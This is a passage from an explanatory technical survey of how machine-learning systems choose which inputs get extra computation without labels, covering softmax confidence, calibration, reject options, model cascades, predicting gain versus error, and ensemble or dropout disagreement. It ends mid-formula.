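# Label-free selection signals for deciding where a learned model should spend extra computation

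## What is decided, and what counts as a label-free signal?

A trained machine-learning model usually performs the same amount of calculation on every input, easy or hard. In adaptive computation, a system first makes a prediction for every input using little computation (the first pass), then does more work on the inputs where that might improve the answer. Engineers have built such systems for face detection, image classification and language models, mostly to get near the accuracy of a computationally heavy method without running it on every input. The system has to choose inputs for extra work without knowing which first-pass answers are wrong, so it uses a number that it can compute without the correct answer, called the selection signal. In machine learning, the correct answer attached to an example is called its "label", so this kind of signal is label-free.

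### The decision

Suppose a small network classifies a stream of photographs. For each one, it outputs a class, and the system uses the same run to compute a signal, such as how evenly the output is spread over the possible classes. A rule called the gate compares this signal with a threshold. If the signal is above the threshold, the system sends the photograph to a larger network and uses that network's answer. Otherwise, it keeps the small network's answer.

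The extra computation can take several forms. In the experiments of *Signed Rescue Routing* (2026), it was a larger language model. Qwen3-4B answered every multiple-choice question, and Qwen3-8B answered only the ones that the gate passed on. It can also be more samples from the same model. In *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference*, Moslem and Kelleher (2026) describe BEST-Route, which draws several responses from a small language model, keeps the one that a separate scoring model rates highest, and turns to a larger model for harder queries. A pathology system might scan a slide at low magnification and then zoom in on a few patches. In chemistry, a surrogate (a network that quickly estimates a molecule's energy in place of the slow calculation) can pass molecules with doubtful estimates to an exact solver. Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*,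 argues more generally that a system can reserve its more compute-intensive algorithms and its human reviewers for the uncertain cases.

Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, formalise the problem for two models. Their rule r(x) equals 1 if the system escalates input x to the second model and 0 if it does not. The overall error rate is the share of inputs that the first model gets wrong with r(x) = 0, plus the share that the second model gets wrong with r(x) = 1. One way to limit escalation is to set a budget and minimise the error rate while escalating at most a fraction τ of the inputs. Another is to add a penalty c, in the same units as error, for each escalation, so that escalating is worthwhile only if it reduces expected error by more than c. Under mild conditions, every budget has a matching penalty that gives the same solution.

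With a budget of 10%, the system can sort a batch by the signal and escalate the top tenth, or, in a stream, set the threshold at the 90th percentile of recent values. With a fixed threshold, the number of escalations varies, and a run of hard inputs increases the computation used.

Choosing among inputs also differs from choosing regions within one input. A classifier gives one answer per photograph, so its single confidence value can rank photographs but not the patches within them. Deciding where to zoom requires a signal with a value for every patch. Such a signal is also harder to check, because most datasets give the correct answer for the whole image but don't record which patch the model should have zoomed in on to correct a wrong answer.

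### How labels enter a label-free signal

A signal counts as label-free if the system can compute it at decision time without the correct answer, even if many labels were used earlier.

Some signals, such as the highest class probability and the spread of answers over repeated runs, need no labels beyond those used to train the low-compute model. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) lists what common signals require, and the entry for the highest class probability is "None". Other signals in the list require fitted statistics of each class, retraining, or a reference set.

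A signal can also come from a second model that learned from labelled errors. The developer runs the low-compute model on examples with known answers, records where it failed, and fits a classifier to predict those failures. *Signed Rescue Routing* tests an error predictor of this type and reserves half of the examples in each benchmark for calibrating its routers. Once fitted, the predictor needs no answers for new questions, but it depends on those questions resembling the examples used to fit it.

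The threshold for the same score can be set with or without labels, depending on what the developer wants to control. A developer who wants at most 2% errors among the answers the system keeps has to test cut-offs on labelled examples. One who wants to escalate a tenth of the traffic needs only unlabelled inputs, because the cut-off is a percentile of the signal.

The oracle, a hypothetical selector with access to the true benefit of every escalation, is not label-free. Jitkrittum and colleagues define one version that compares both models' answers with the correct one, only to measure the room for improvement. They also consider a rule that compares the two models' confidence. This rule uses no labels, but it can't save computation because the second model must run on every input before the comparison, so a usable signal must also be available before the second model runs.

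Researchers still need labels to find out whether a signal works. Every accuracy figure for a selection signal comes from data with known answers.

### Softmax confidence and the sources of doubt

The last layer of a classifier produces one raw score, or logit, per class. The softmax function turns these scores into positive numbers that add up to one by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The largest, 0.67, is the softmax confidence. One minus that value takes about the least extra computation of any selection signal, because the first pass has already produced the confidence. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed softmax confidence as the baseline for spotting mistakes and inputs from outside the training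 distribution, and it remains the standard point of comparison.

Low confidence can have more than one cause. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data, such as a scrawled digit that half of readers take for a 4 and half for a 9. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, such as a bird species absent from its training photographs, and more data could reduce it. Gillis and Trappenberg warn that the division is a modelling convention, because the same variability can count as either kind, depending on the model and the features it receives. This matters for extra computation. If a smudge makes a digit unreadable at low resolution, the uncertainty is aleatoric for a model that sees only the low-resolution image. A sharper view may still remove the smudge, unless it is on the paper itself.

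The bird example also involves distribution shift, a difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use. A new camera, another hospital or a change in what users ask can cause it. Shift can make the low-compute answers, the signal and the threshold unreliable at the same time, and the signal may not reveal it.

### Measuring how well a signal ranks

A gate with a limited compute budget only needs the signal to rank the cases that should get extra computation above the rest, so most evaluations measure ranking. The table lists six inputs in order of the low-compute model's confidence. For each number of inputs kept, the last two columns give the error rate among the kept answers, first in the model's own order and then in a perfect order.

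| Input | Confidence | Cheap answer | Error rate, model's order | Error rate, perfect order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.99 | right | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.98 | right | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.96 | right | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0.95 | wrong | 1/4 | 0 |
| E | 0.93 | right | 1/5 | 1/5 |
| F | 0.90 | wrong | 1/3 | 1/3 |

The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that the signal ranks a random bad case above a random good one. Here the bad cases are the two wrong answers, D and F, and the signal is low confidence. Two wrong answers and four right ones make eight pairs. F has lower confidence than A, B, C and E, so all four of its pairs are in the correct order. D has lower confidence than A, B and C but higher than E, so three of its pairs are. The AUROC is therefore 7/8, or 0.875. A tie counts as half a pair, a random signal scores 0.5 on average, and a perfect signal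 scores 1.

Plotting the fourth column against coverage gives the risk-coverage curve. Coverage is the share of answers that the system keeps without spending extra computation, and risk is the error rate among them. Unlike the single AUROC figure, the curve lets a developer read the risk at the budget the system will have. In the example, the signal does as well as the perfect order at every coverage except four in six, where it keeps D instead of E. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, plot accuracy instead of risk and study the gap between the actual curve and the perfect one.

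AUROC can overstate a signal's usefulness when errors are rare. Hendrycks and Gimpel tested softmax confidence on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with a network that misclassified about 5% of the test images. The AUROC was 93%, but the area under the precision-recall curve, which takes account of precision (the share of flagged inputs that are errors), was 43%, compared with 5% for a random signal. A gate using this signal would do far better than chance but could still use much of its extra computation on answers that were already right.

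When the low-compute pass predicts a quantity, such as an energy, its answers are not simply right or wrong, so researchers often use rank correlation to compare the signal with the error. Spearman's rank correlation replaces each signal value and each actual error with its rank, then correlates the ranks. A value of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation, and −1 means the reverse order. If four molecules rank 1, 2, 3, 4 by signal and 2, 1, 3, 4 by actual error, the rank correlation is 0.8.

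### Good order, wrong numbers

Calibration is a different property. A model is calibrated if 80% of the answers it gives a confidence of 0.8 are right, and likewise at every other confidence level. The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between each bin's average confidence and its share of right answers, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it.

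The confidences for the six inputs above rank the answers well but are badly calibrated. They average 0.95, while only two thirds of the answers are right. Raising each confidence to the ninth power gives 0.91, 0.83, 0.69, 0.63, 0.52 and 0.39, which average 0.66, almost exactly the true accuracy. The ranking is unchanged, so the AUROC is still 7/8, and a gate that escalates the two least confident inputs still picks E and F. But a gate that escalates everything under 0.8 goes from escalating none of the inputs to escalating four. Calibration therefore matters when a decision depends on the confidence value itself, as with a fixed threshold, but not when the gate escalates a fixed number of the least confident inputs.

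Conversely, a model that is right 70% of the time and outputs a confidence of 0.7 for every input is perfectly calibrated but has an AUROC of 0.5.

Real networks show the first pattern. On CIFAR-10, where Hendrycks and Gimpel measured that AUROC of 93%, the network's average confidence on its wrong answers was 80%. They also fed random noise to a network trained to recognize handwritten digits, and its average confidence was 91%. Confidence still separated noise from digits with an AUROC of 90%, because real digits tended to score even higher.

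Rabanser and Papernot conclude that recalibration that preserves the order of the scores does not change which inputs are accepted at a given coverage. The most common method, temperature scaling, divides all the logits by one constant before the softmax. This can reorder inputs slightly, because the effect on an input's top probability also depends on its other logits. In their tests with three networks on CIFAR-100, temperature scaling consistently improved calibration but left the ranking about as far from the perfect order as before. A developer whose signal ranks inputs poorly needs new information about the inputs, which rescaling does not provide.

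### From rejection to adaptive computation

The first gates chose between answering and refusing. C. K. Chow worked on character recognition in the 1950s and asked when a machine should decline to read a character. In the form that Rabanser gives, a right answer has a loss of 0, a wrong answer a loss of 1, and a rejection a fixed loss. If the most likely class has probability p, answering has an expected loss of 1 − p, so the machine should reject whenever 1 − p exceeds the rejection loss. If that loss is 0.2, the machine answers only when p is at least 0.8. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) states the same rule as a threshold on the highest class probability, which makes today's softmax gate a direct descendant that uses the network's estimate in place of the true probability.

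Chow's *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970) shows that the error rate of the optimum system can be calculated from its reject function, the share of inputs it rejects at each threshold. This is useful when labels are missing, because counting rejections requires none. However, the result requires a system that uses the true class probabilities, and an overconfident network does not. Later work separated two reasons to reject an input. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), call them ambiguity, when the input lies where classes overlap, and novelty, when it lies where the training data were sparse.

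Detector cascades spend more computation on inputs they cannot yet rule out, instead of refusing to classify them. Viola and Jones (2001), in *Rapid Object Detection using a Boosted Cascade of Simple Features*, searched photographs for faces by examining small windows at many positions and sizes. Almost none of these windows contains a face; one of their test sets had 507 faces in 75 million windows. The first stage of their detector therefore computes only two simple contrasts between rectangles, which takes about 60 processor instructions, and discards windows that seem unlikely to contain a face. They lowered its threshold on labelled validation images until it passed every face, which meant it also passed 40% of the windows without one. The remaining windows go to a slightly more complex stage, trained on examples that earlier stages let through, and so on for 38 stages. The whole cascade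 contains over 6,000 features, but on that test set it computed only about 10 per window on average. The detector ran at 15 frames per second on a 700 MHz Pentium III.

This method selected regions within a single input and used labels only during training. The first stage's threshold favors keeping windows, because later stages can't recover a face it discards, while a background window that gets through takes only a little extra time.

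Current systems apply the same scheme to language models. Moslem and Kelleher distinguish routing, which picks a model from the query alone, from cascading, which looks at a first answer before deciding whether to escalate. Some of the methods they cover use a single model and decide whether it should reason step by step, or how long it may do so. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds repeated sampling, search and outside tools to the ways a deployed system can use more computation on a hard case. Chow's rule assigns one fixed penalty to whatever follows a rejection, but in these systems a rejected input may go to a larger model, which can also be wrong and on some inputs replaces a right answer with a wrong one.

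## Should the signal predict errors or the gain from more computation?

The probability that the first model's answer is wrong differs from the expected gain from escalating to the second model, because the second model can be wrong too. If both are wrong, the extra computation does not improve accuracy. A signal can therefore rank inputs well by one quantity and badly by the other.

### The optimal rule

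For an input x, let p₁(x) be the probability that the first model's answer is correct, and p₂(x) the same probability for the second model. These are true probabilities, which a model's confidence only estimates. Keeping the first answer has an expected loss of 1 − p₁(x). Escalating has an expected loss of 1 − p₂(x), plus the price c of the extra computation. Escalating is better when

1 − p₂(x) + c < 1 − p₁(x), or equivalently p₂(x) − p₁(x) > c.

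The overall loss is an average over inputs, and a decision about one input does not change the loss on another, so applying this test to every input minimises the overall loss. Jitkrittum and colleagues prove that no other rule does better. If the system has a fixed compute budget instead of a penalty for each escalation, it escalates inputs in decreasing order of p₂ − p₁ until the budget runs out or the difference falls to zero.

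Suppose c is 0.05, so an input goes to the second model only if the gain, p₂ − p₁, exceeds 0.05. An input with p₁ = 0.60 and p₂ = 0.62 stays with the first model despite its 40% chance of error, because the gain is only 0.02. If p₁ is 0.85 and p₂ is 0.97, the gain is 0.12 and the input goes to the second model, even though the first answer is probably right. The loss from a wrong decision is the difference between the gain and c, which is 0.03 for the first input and 0.07 for the second, so mistakes close to the threshold do little harm.

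If the second model is always right, p₂ equals 1 and the test becomes 1 − p₁(x) > c. This is Chow's rule again, so in this case predicting errors is the same as predicting gain.

### A thousand inputs

Suppose the first model answers 800 of 1,000 inputs correctly. The second model corrects 100 of the 200 errors but gets 40 of the other 800 inputs wrong, so it would answer 860 correctly on its own. The table gives the average net gain in correct answers for three ways of choosing which inputs to send to the second model.

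| Selector | 100 escalations | 200 escalations | 300 escalations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 6 | 12 | 18 |
| Perfect error detector | 50 | 100 | 95 |
| Oracle | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Escalating everything gains 60 right answers, or 0.06 per input, so 100 random escalations gain 6 on average. The error detector ranks every error above every right answer, but it ranks the errors without regard to whether the second model can repair them, so half of its first 100 escalations repair nothing. After 200 escalations no errors are left, and it starts to escalate right answers, 5% of which the second model breaks. The oracle escalates the 100 repairable errors first.

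Real detectors also escalate some right answers. If a share q of the 100 escalated inputs are errors, the expected gain is 50q − 5(1 − q), or 55q − 5. A detector with q = 0.6 has an expected gain of 28, which is far more than random choice but far less than the oracle. Better error detection alone could raise the gain to at most 50, when q = 1.

The order among the errors can also be worse than random. If the detector put the 100 unrepairable errors first, its AUROC for errors would still be 1, but the first 100 escalations would gain nothing. This could easily happen, because the inputs that are hardest for a small model may also be too hard for a large one.

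Breakage on this scale is realistic. *Chinese Decision* (2026) describes a family of language models that choose among candidate answers in a single pass. Moving from the 2-billion-parameter model to the 4-billion-parameter one fixed 14,317 decisions and broke 8,640, for a net gain of 5,677. An oracle that sent only the repairable decisions to the larger model would have gained about two and a half times as much as switching everything to it. The net gain was 8.5% of the legal decisions and 7.1% of the financial ones, but only 1.7% of the general and medical ones. The subject of a question can therefore help predict the gain, but an error detector ignores this information.

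### When the first model's confidence is enough

A confidence gate uses only an estimate of p₁. Jitkrittum and colleagues show that ranking inputs by the true p₁ matches the optimal rule at every budget if p₁ and p₁ − p₂ rank the inputs in the same order.

If p₁ is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 on three inputs and p₂ is 0.95 on all of them, the gains are 0.05, 0.35 and 0.65, so the least certain input gains the most. This order can also hold when the second model is less accurate on the less certain inputs, as long as its accuracy falls more slowly than the first model's. For example, if p₂ is 0.95, 0.80 and 0.65, the gains are 0.05, 0.20 and 0.35. But if p₂ is 0.95, 0.85 and 0.35, the gains are 0.05, 0.25 and 0.05. A confidence gate would still escalate the third input first, although the second would gain five times as much.

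*Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) turns this into two checks that a developer can run on labelled data. The small model must do worse on the cases it escalates than on those it keeps, and the large model must do better than the small one on the escalated cases. The study ran both checks on three model families, using the task of grading students' work. The small models' agreement with human graders, measured by Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance, with 1 as perfect), was 0.37 to 0.62 lower on escalated cases. The large model helped more for Claude and Gemini than for GPT. The small GPT model escalated 47% of cases, so many of them were only moderately hard.

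Jitkrittum and colleagues built three situations in which confidence fails. In the first, a small network trained on all classes of ImageNet, a large photograph collection, classified each image before a second network that specialized in dogs. The second network was trained on every training image of the 119 dog classes and a varying fraction of the other images. When it was trained on all the other images, the first network's confidence worked about as well as a rule that also used the second network's confidence. With 4% or 2% of them, the first network's confidence did worse than that rule, because it sent the specialist photographs of things other than dogs whenever the first network was uncertain about them.

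The second situation was label noise. The researchers gave random labels to the training images of 10 or 25 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100. Neither network could do better than chance on those classes, so escalation could not help, but the system kept escalating their images because the first network had low confidence on them.

To test distribution shift, they trained both networks on 500 images for each common class and 50 for each rare one, then tested on equal numbers of each. The larger network performed better on the rare classes, so its advantage depended on the class. The first network's confidence was a poor indicator of this variation.

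On the unmodified versions of these datasets, where the second network was a stronger generalist, confidence was hard to improve on. This arrangement is common in practice and explains much of the success of confidence gates.

### Hard tasks and hopeless tasks

Many systems spend the most computation on their hardest inputs. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach using the published results of 16 systems on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 software tasks taken from real GitHub issues. In each task, a system must write a code change that passes hidden tests. A task's difficulty was the share of the 16 systems that failed to solve it. The four systems that solved the fewest tasks formed the bottom tier, and the four that solved the most formed the top tier. The gain on a task was the top tier's success rate minus the bottom tier's.

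The rank correlation between difficulty and gain was −0.78, so harder tasks tended to gain less. Upgrading the hardest quarter of the tasks to the premium tier gave an overall success rate of 5.4%, compared with 18.0% for upgrading a random quarter. Seventy-six tasks had not been solved by any of the 16 systems, and the budget covered 75 upgrades. Choosing the hardest tasks therefore spent every upgrade where the measured gain was zero.

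Some of that correlation follows from computing both quantities on the same systems. If b, m and t are a task's success rates among the bottom four, middle eight and top four systems, its difficulty is 1 − (b + 2m + t)/4 and its gain is t − b. If one more top system solves the task, perhaps by luck, the gain rises by 0.25 and the difficulty falls by 0.06, which pushes the correlation down. An extra success in the bottom tier lowers both gain and difficulty, which pushes the correlation up, but such successes were rare. The figures for random choice imply that the top four solved roughly 56% of tasks and the bottom four about 5%, so gain is nearly equal to t, which is also part of the difficulty score.

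The correlation did not have to be negative, however. If the top four systems had solved every task, including those no other system solved, the harder tasks would have gained more. The best systems' failure on the hardest tasks is therefore a real finding. Without the 76 unsolved tasks, the correlation was −0.49, though this figure still uses the same systems to measure both difficulty and gain. A cleaner test would measure difficulty with the middle eight systems and gain with the other eight, and the correlation would probably be weaker but still negative.

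Other datasets do not show the same pattern. The correlation was +0.06 on BIRD, a benchmark of database queries, and +0.26 on 150 problems from MATH, a set of competition problems with official difficulty levels. On MATH, more computation raised accuracy from 65.3% to 82.3%, and the harder problems benefited most. The MATH difficulty levels came from outside the experiment, which removes the shared arithmetic. However, the subject and the models also changed, so we cannot tell from this comparison how much of the −0.78 was an artefact.

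In any case, a gate cannot use this measure of difficulty, because it requires the outcomes. He and colleagues also had two language models forecast difficulty from the issue text alone. The forecasts' correlations with gain were −0.09 and +0.06, and routing by predicted difficulty gave 18.1% success, about the same as random choice. Unlike the ranking based on outcomes, the predicted ranking did no harm here, but it carried almost no information about where more computation would help.

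Forecasting the gain directly worked no better. The researchers asked language models to estimate the chance that a basic system would solve each task and the chance that an advanced one would. The separate forecasts correlated with actual success at up to 0.39, but the difference between them correlated with the gain at only −0.07 to +0.05. Subtracting one forecast from the other removes what they share, mostly a general sense of how hard the task is, and leaves the errors of both.

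Evidence from a first attempt was more useful. On tasks where the first attempt failed, a model's assessment of that attempt predicted whether one of seven further attempts would succeed, with an AUROC of 0.65. This is modest, but it suggests that a gate should use the first answer to decide whether to spend more computation.

In the same study, He and colleagues proposed ranking tasks by the harm a failure would do. If some failures do more harm than others, the optimal rule multiplies the gain by a weight w(x) for the harm of an error on that input. They had a small language model read each issue and grade the likely harm from 0, for faults such as bad formatting, to 2, for faults such as silent data corruption. Routing by this grade raised success on the 44 most serious tasks from 19.4% under random choice to 51.1%. Overall success stayed about the same, at 18.4%, because the grade was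 nearly uncorrelated with the gain.

### Why the middle often gains most

The rule extends from two models to any number of computation levels. Zhai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation for Reasoning LLMs via Constrained Policy Optimization*, let a language model answer each question 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 times and took the most common answer. For each question their oracle picks the number of samples b that maximises

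accuracy(x, b) − λ · cost(b),

where λ is a price per unit of computation, like c above. Raising λ can only reduce the total cost, so a simple search finds the price that fits a given average budget.

The number of samples the oracle assigned followed an inverted U as difficulty increased. It gave one sample to most easy questions and to most questions that the model almost never got right, and spent the rest on questions in between. Even with an average budget of three samples per question, 69% of the MATH questions given to DeepSeek-V3 received only one. Going from 1 sample to 16 raised that model's accuracy by 5.2 percentage points on level 2 questions, 7.2 on level 3 and 2.9 on level 4. Two other models also gained most on level 3.

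Majority voting explains the shape. Suppose a question has two possible answers and each sample is right with probability p. A majority vote over three samples raises accuracy from 0.99 to almost 1, and from 0.80 to 0.90. It leaves an accuracy of 0.50 unchanged and lowers 0.30 to 0.22. If the wrong answers are spread over many values, the right one can win with well under half the votes. In the group of questions that benefited most, accuracy rose from about 0.35 with one sample to about 0.9 with 16.

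The oracle's exact choices deserve some caution. The researchers collected 48 responses per question, which make only three separate groups of 16, so the estimated accuracy at 16 samples can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. Because the oracle picks the best of several noisy estimates, some of its apparent gain will be luck. The overall pattern of its choices is more reliable, since a question the model almost always answers correctly has little room to improve.

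A gate can use this pattern by escalating inputs in a middle band of confidence and leaving out the least confident ones. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) tested such a band after finding that problems of intermediate difficulty gained most from a stronger model. In its best result, with Phi-4 as the weaker model, the gate escalated 13.57% of the problems and accuracy was 76.43%, compared with 72.07% for random routing. But the band needs two thresholds, and their best values depend on the second model, because a stronger second model would solve some of the problems below the lower threshold.

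### Uncertainty that more computation does not remove

Epistemic uncertainty, unlike aleatoric uncertainty, is usually defined as the uncertainty that more data would remove. A gate that escalates the inputs with the most epistemic uncertainty will therefore not necessarily choose the ones that would gain most from more computation. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) disputes even that more data would remove it.

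Young's example has inputs of two types, A and B, and a hidden bit that is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Type A labels are independent coin flips, and type B labels always equal the hidden bit. The model is trained only on type A data and has to predict a label on type B. The standard measure of epistemic uncertainty is mutual information, which here is the amount by which learning the hidden bit would reduce uncertainty about the label. It equals one bit, so all of the uncertainty counts as epistemic. No amount of additional type A data would reduce this uncertainty, but a single labeled type B example would remove it.

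Young concludes that whether uncertainty is reducible depends on both the uncertainty and how data is collected, and divides uncertainty into three parts: aleatoric, epistemic that more of the same data would remove, and epistemic that only data from a different source would remove. In response to the objection that "reducible" always meant reducible by some data in principle, Young argues that this definition already accepts that reducibility depends on the data. Young adds that systems which respond to high epistemic uncertainty by collecting more of the same data rely on a stricter meaning, that more of the same data would reduce it.

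Young discusses only data, but the argument also applies to computation. A larger network trained on the same type A examples still has to guess the hidden bit, as does a vote over a thousand samples from it. Both p₁ and p₂ are 0.5, so the gain is zero even though the epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum. A second step that can look up a type B example has p₂ = 1. In chemistry, a larger surrogate trained on the same molecules may repeat the smaller one's error, while an exact solver calculates the energy from physical equations without relying on the training set.

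More computation can also remove uncertainty without any new data. The product of two twelve-digit numbers involves no noise, and a language model may have fully learned the method of multiplication. Its immediate answer will probably still be wrong, while a step-by-step answer may be right. Even a good estimate of epistemic uncertainty is therefore not enough to determine whether a particular second step would help.

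### Learning the gain from reference runs

If neither confidence nor epistemic uncertainty measures gain, a developer can try to train a predictor of it. The developer trains it like an error predictor, but runs both models on the labelled examples and fits the predictor to the difference between their results. The gate can then use the predictor without running the second model.

Jitkrittum and colleagues trained a small network to predict the gain from using a second model, given only the first model's class probabilities. The training target was 1 if only the second model was right, −1 if only the first was, and 0 otherwise. The network beat confidence in all three of their failure cases. For example, it learned to send dogs to the dog specialist. But when the specialist was also trained on 8% of the non-dog images, its advantage became less predictable. The network then fitted its training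 examples well but did badly on new ones, even though its hidden layers had only 64 and 16 units.

Gain is harder to predict than error. In the thousand-input example, 200 inputs are errors, but only 140 have a nonzero gain, and 40 of those gains are negative. Chance mistakes by both models add noise to the gain. *Structure, Association, and Decision Value* (2026), a study of routing for African languages, uses the change in the probability given to the correct answer as a smoother measure of gain, but found it unsuitable for training the router itself.

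Results so far are mixed. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) studies systems where a judge model scores several candidate answers to each prompt. The margin between scores, an obvious measure of uncertainty, explained 0.1% of the variance in the gain from more computation. Adding the average score raised that share to 2.8%, and a router using both achieved 11% to 31% of the improvement available over random choice, depending on the budget.

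Zhai and colleagues report better figures for a classifier that imitates their oracle from 16 features that take little computation, such as question length and the entropy of one quick answer. It agreed with the oracle on 91% to 99% of questions in the main results. In a test with ten random splits, it agreed on 82%, compared with 75% for a rule that gave every question one sample, and it still raised accuracy from 0.478 to 0.529. The data for that test contained each question nine times, once for each combination of three models and three budgets, so unless the splits kept the copies together, the classifier had already seen most of its test questions.

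Physical simulation is a favourable case because a slow solver can produce as many reference solutions as the developer's computing budget allows. In *Learning When to Refine*, Tong (2026) used neural operators, networks that advance a simulated field, such as the state of a fluid, one time step at a time. A second network proposes a correction for each patch of the field, but the system can apply only a limited number over the whole simulation. During training, Tong used the reference solution to measure each patch's gain, the fall in error when the system added its correction to those already chosen. A selector learned to use the predicted fields and proposed corrections to rank patches by this gain, so it needs no reference solution after training.

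A separate policy decided how many corrections to apply at each time step. Tong trained one version on the error at the next step and another on the error over the rest of the simulation. The table shows the average error over whole simulations of shallow water and of the Brusselator, a model of a chemical reaction. The three correction schedules used the same patch selector and applied the same total number of corrections.

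| Timing of corrections | Shallow water | Brusselator |
|---|---|---|
| No corrections | 0.740 | 0.1016 |
| Random | 0.708 | 0.1051 |
| Trained on the next step | 0.730 | 0.1019 |
| Trained on the whole simulation | 0.691 | 0.0995 |

On shallow water, the policy trained on immediate gain did worse than random timing. Each prediction becomes the input to the next step, so a correction that helps little now can prevent larger errors later. On the Brusselator, correcting at random times was worse than not correcting at all, another case of negative gain. The long-range policy's advantage there was only about as large as the variation between its three training runs.

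The savings in this system are still hypothetical because the selector compares finished proposals, so the second network has to compute one for every patch at every step. On shallow water, it computes 1,088 proposals (64 patches over 17 steps), and the system applies 32. Tong therefore claims better use of a fixed number of corrections, but does not claim a proportional saving in time.

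## What does disagreement among ensemble members or dropout passes reveal?

Low softmax confidence can come from ambiguous data or from gaps in training, and one network's output cannot distinguish between them. Comparing several predictions for the same input sometimes can, because the predictions tend to differ where the training data did not settle the answer. These predictions come from separately trained networks (an ensemble) or from repeated runs of one network with random units switched off (dropout). Both methods take more computation than a single pass, so their disagreement is useful only if it improves on the confidence from that pass.

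### Two ways to get several predictions

A deep ensemble is a set of M networks with the same architecture and training data but different random starting weights. The networks also end training with different weights, so their outputs may differ, though they are usually similar near the training examples. The system runs all M networks on an input and averages their class probabilities. Gillis and Trappenberg say five members is a common choice and that adding more brings diminishing returns. An ensemble of five needs five times as much training, storage and inference as a single network.

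Monte Carlo dropout needs only one trained network. Dropout is a training technique that sets each unit's output to zero with a fixed probability at every step, so that the network does not come to depend on a few units. Normally it stops when training ends. In 2016, Gal and Ghahramani proposed leaving it on and running the network several times. A layer then computes

y = σ(W(Dx) + b),

where x is the previous layer's output, W and b are the layer's weights and biases, σ is a nonlinear function, and D is a diagonal matrix of random zeros and ones. Each pass draws a new D, so thirty passes give thirty predictions. Training and storage cost the same as for one network, but every extra prediction takes another pass.

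An ensemble covers a wider range of possible networks than dropout does. Gillis and Trappenberg describe the training error as a landscape over all settings of the weights, with many separate valleys. The ensemble's independently trained members end in different valleys, while dropout passes all stay close to the one valley that the single network reached. Dropout therefore tends to underestimate epistemic uncertainty, especially far from the training data. Deep ensembles have usually done better in benchmarks, but their lead shrinks once the individual members are well calibrated.

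### Three entropies and a variance

Entropy measures how evenly a distribution is spread over the classes. For class probabilities p₁, …, p_K it is

H(p) = −Σ p_k log₂ p_k,

which is 0 bits when one class has all the probability and 1 bit for an even split between two classes. Let p_m be the output of member m and p̄ the average over all M members. Three quantities summarise the ensemble:

- Predictive entropy is H(p̄), the entropy of the average prediction.
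- Mean member entropy is (1/M) Σ H(p_m), the average of the members' own entropies.
- Mutual information is the first minus the second, H(p̄) − (1/M) Σ H(p_m).

Mutual information here is how much knowing which member made a prediction would reduce uncertainty about the class. The table shows four members on two inputs with two possible classes.

| | Input A | Input B |
|---|---|---|
| Members 1 and 2 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.99, 0.01 |
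| Members 3 and 4 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.01, 0.99 |
| Average prediction | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.50 |
| Predictive entropy | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Mean member entropy | 1 bit | 0.08 bits |
| Mutual information | 0 bits | 0.92 bits |

Each member's entropy on input B is −0.99 log₂ 0.99 − 0.01 log₂ 0.01 ≈ 0.08 bits. By the usual convention, the mean member entropy is the aleatoric part of the uncertainty and the mutual information is the epistemic part. A gate that uses the average prediction treats inputs A and B the same, while one that uses mutual information escalates B but not A.

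Whether B is the better choice depends on what the second step is. The average prediction has an even chance of being right on each input, so the gain depends only on how accurate the second step is on each. A model trained on much more data may classify B correctly but not A if A's image is ambiguous, so mutual information ranks them correctly. If the second step gets a sharper image, A may gain as much as B. An exact solver is right on both inputs and gains 0.5 on each, so the gate should give them equal priority, as predictive entropy does. A larger network trained on the same examples may gain nothing on either.

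When the prediction is a quantity, each member can output a mean μ_m and a noise variance σ_m². The total variance is then the average of the σ_m² (the aleatoric part) plus the variance of the μ_m (the epistemic part). Many surrogates output only an energy, without a variance, so disagreement among members is the only signal available. If four networks predict −10.0, −10.2, −9.9 and −10.1, the mean is −10.05 and the standard deviation, dividing by M − 1, is 0.13. The standard deviation would still be 0.13 if the true energy were −12, because the calculation uses only the predictions.

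### Votes as a gate

*Agreement-Based Cascading for Efficient Inference* (Kolawole, Dennis and colleagues, 2025) uses disagreement among models to decide when to run larger ones. A group of k small models classifies the input. If the winning class's share of the votes is above a threshold, the system returns that class. Otherwise it passes the input to the next tier, which contains larger models. With three models and a threshold of two thirds, the system keeps only unanimous answers. When the models' probabilities are available, the system can use the average probability of the winning class instead of its vote share. The method needs almost no fitting, because the models come ready-made from public collections and setting the threshold takes about 100 validation examples.

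Kolawole and colleagues call a rule safe if the system keeps a wrong answer on at most a fraction ε of all inputs. The cascade's error rate is then at most the large model's plus ε, because kept answers add at most ε and the large model cannot make more errors on the escalated inputs than it would on all inputs.

As a share of the cost of running the large model on everything, the average cost is

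k^(1−ρ) γ + P(escalate),

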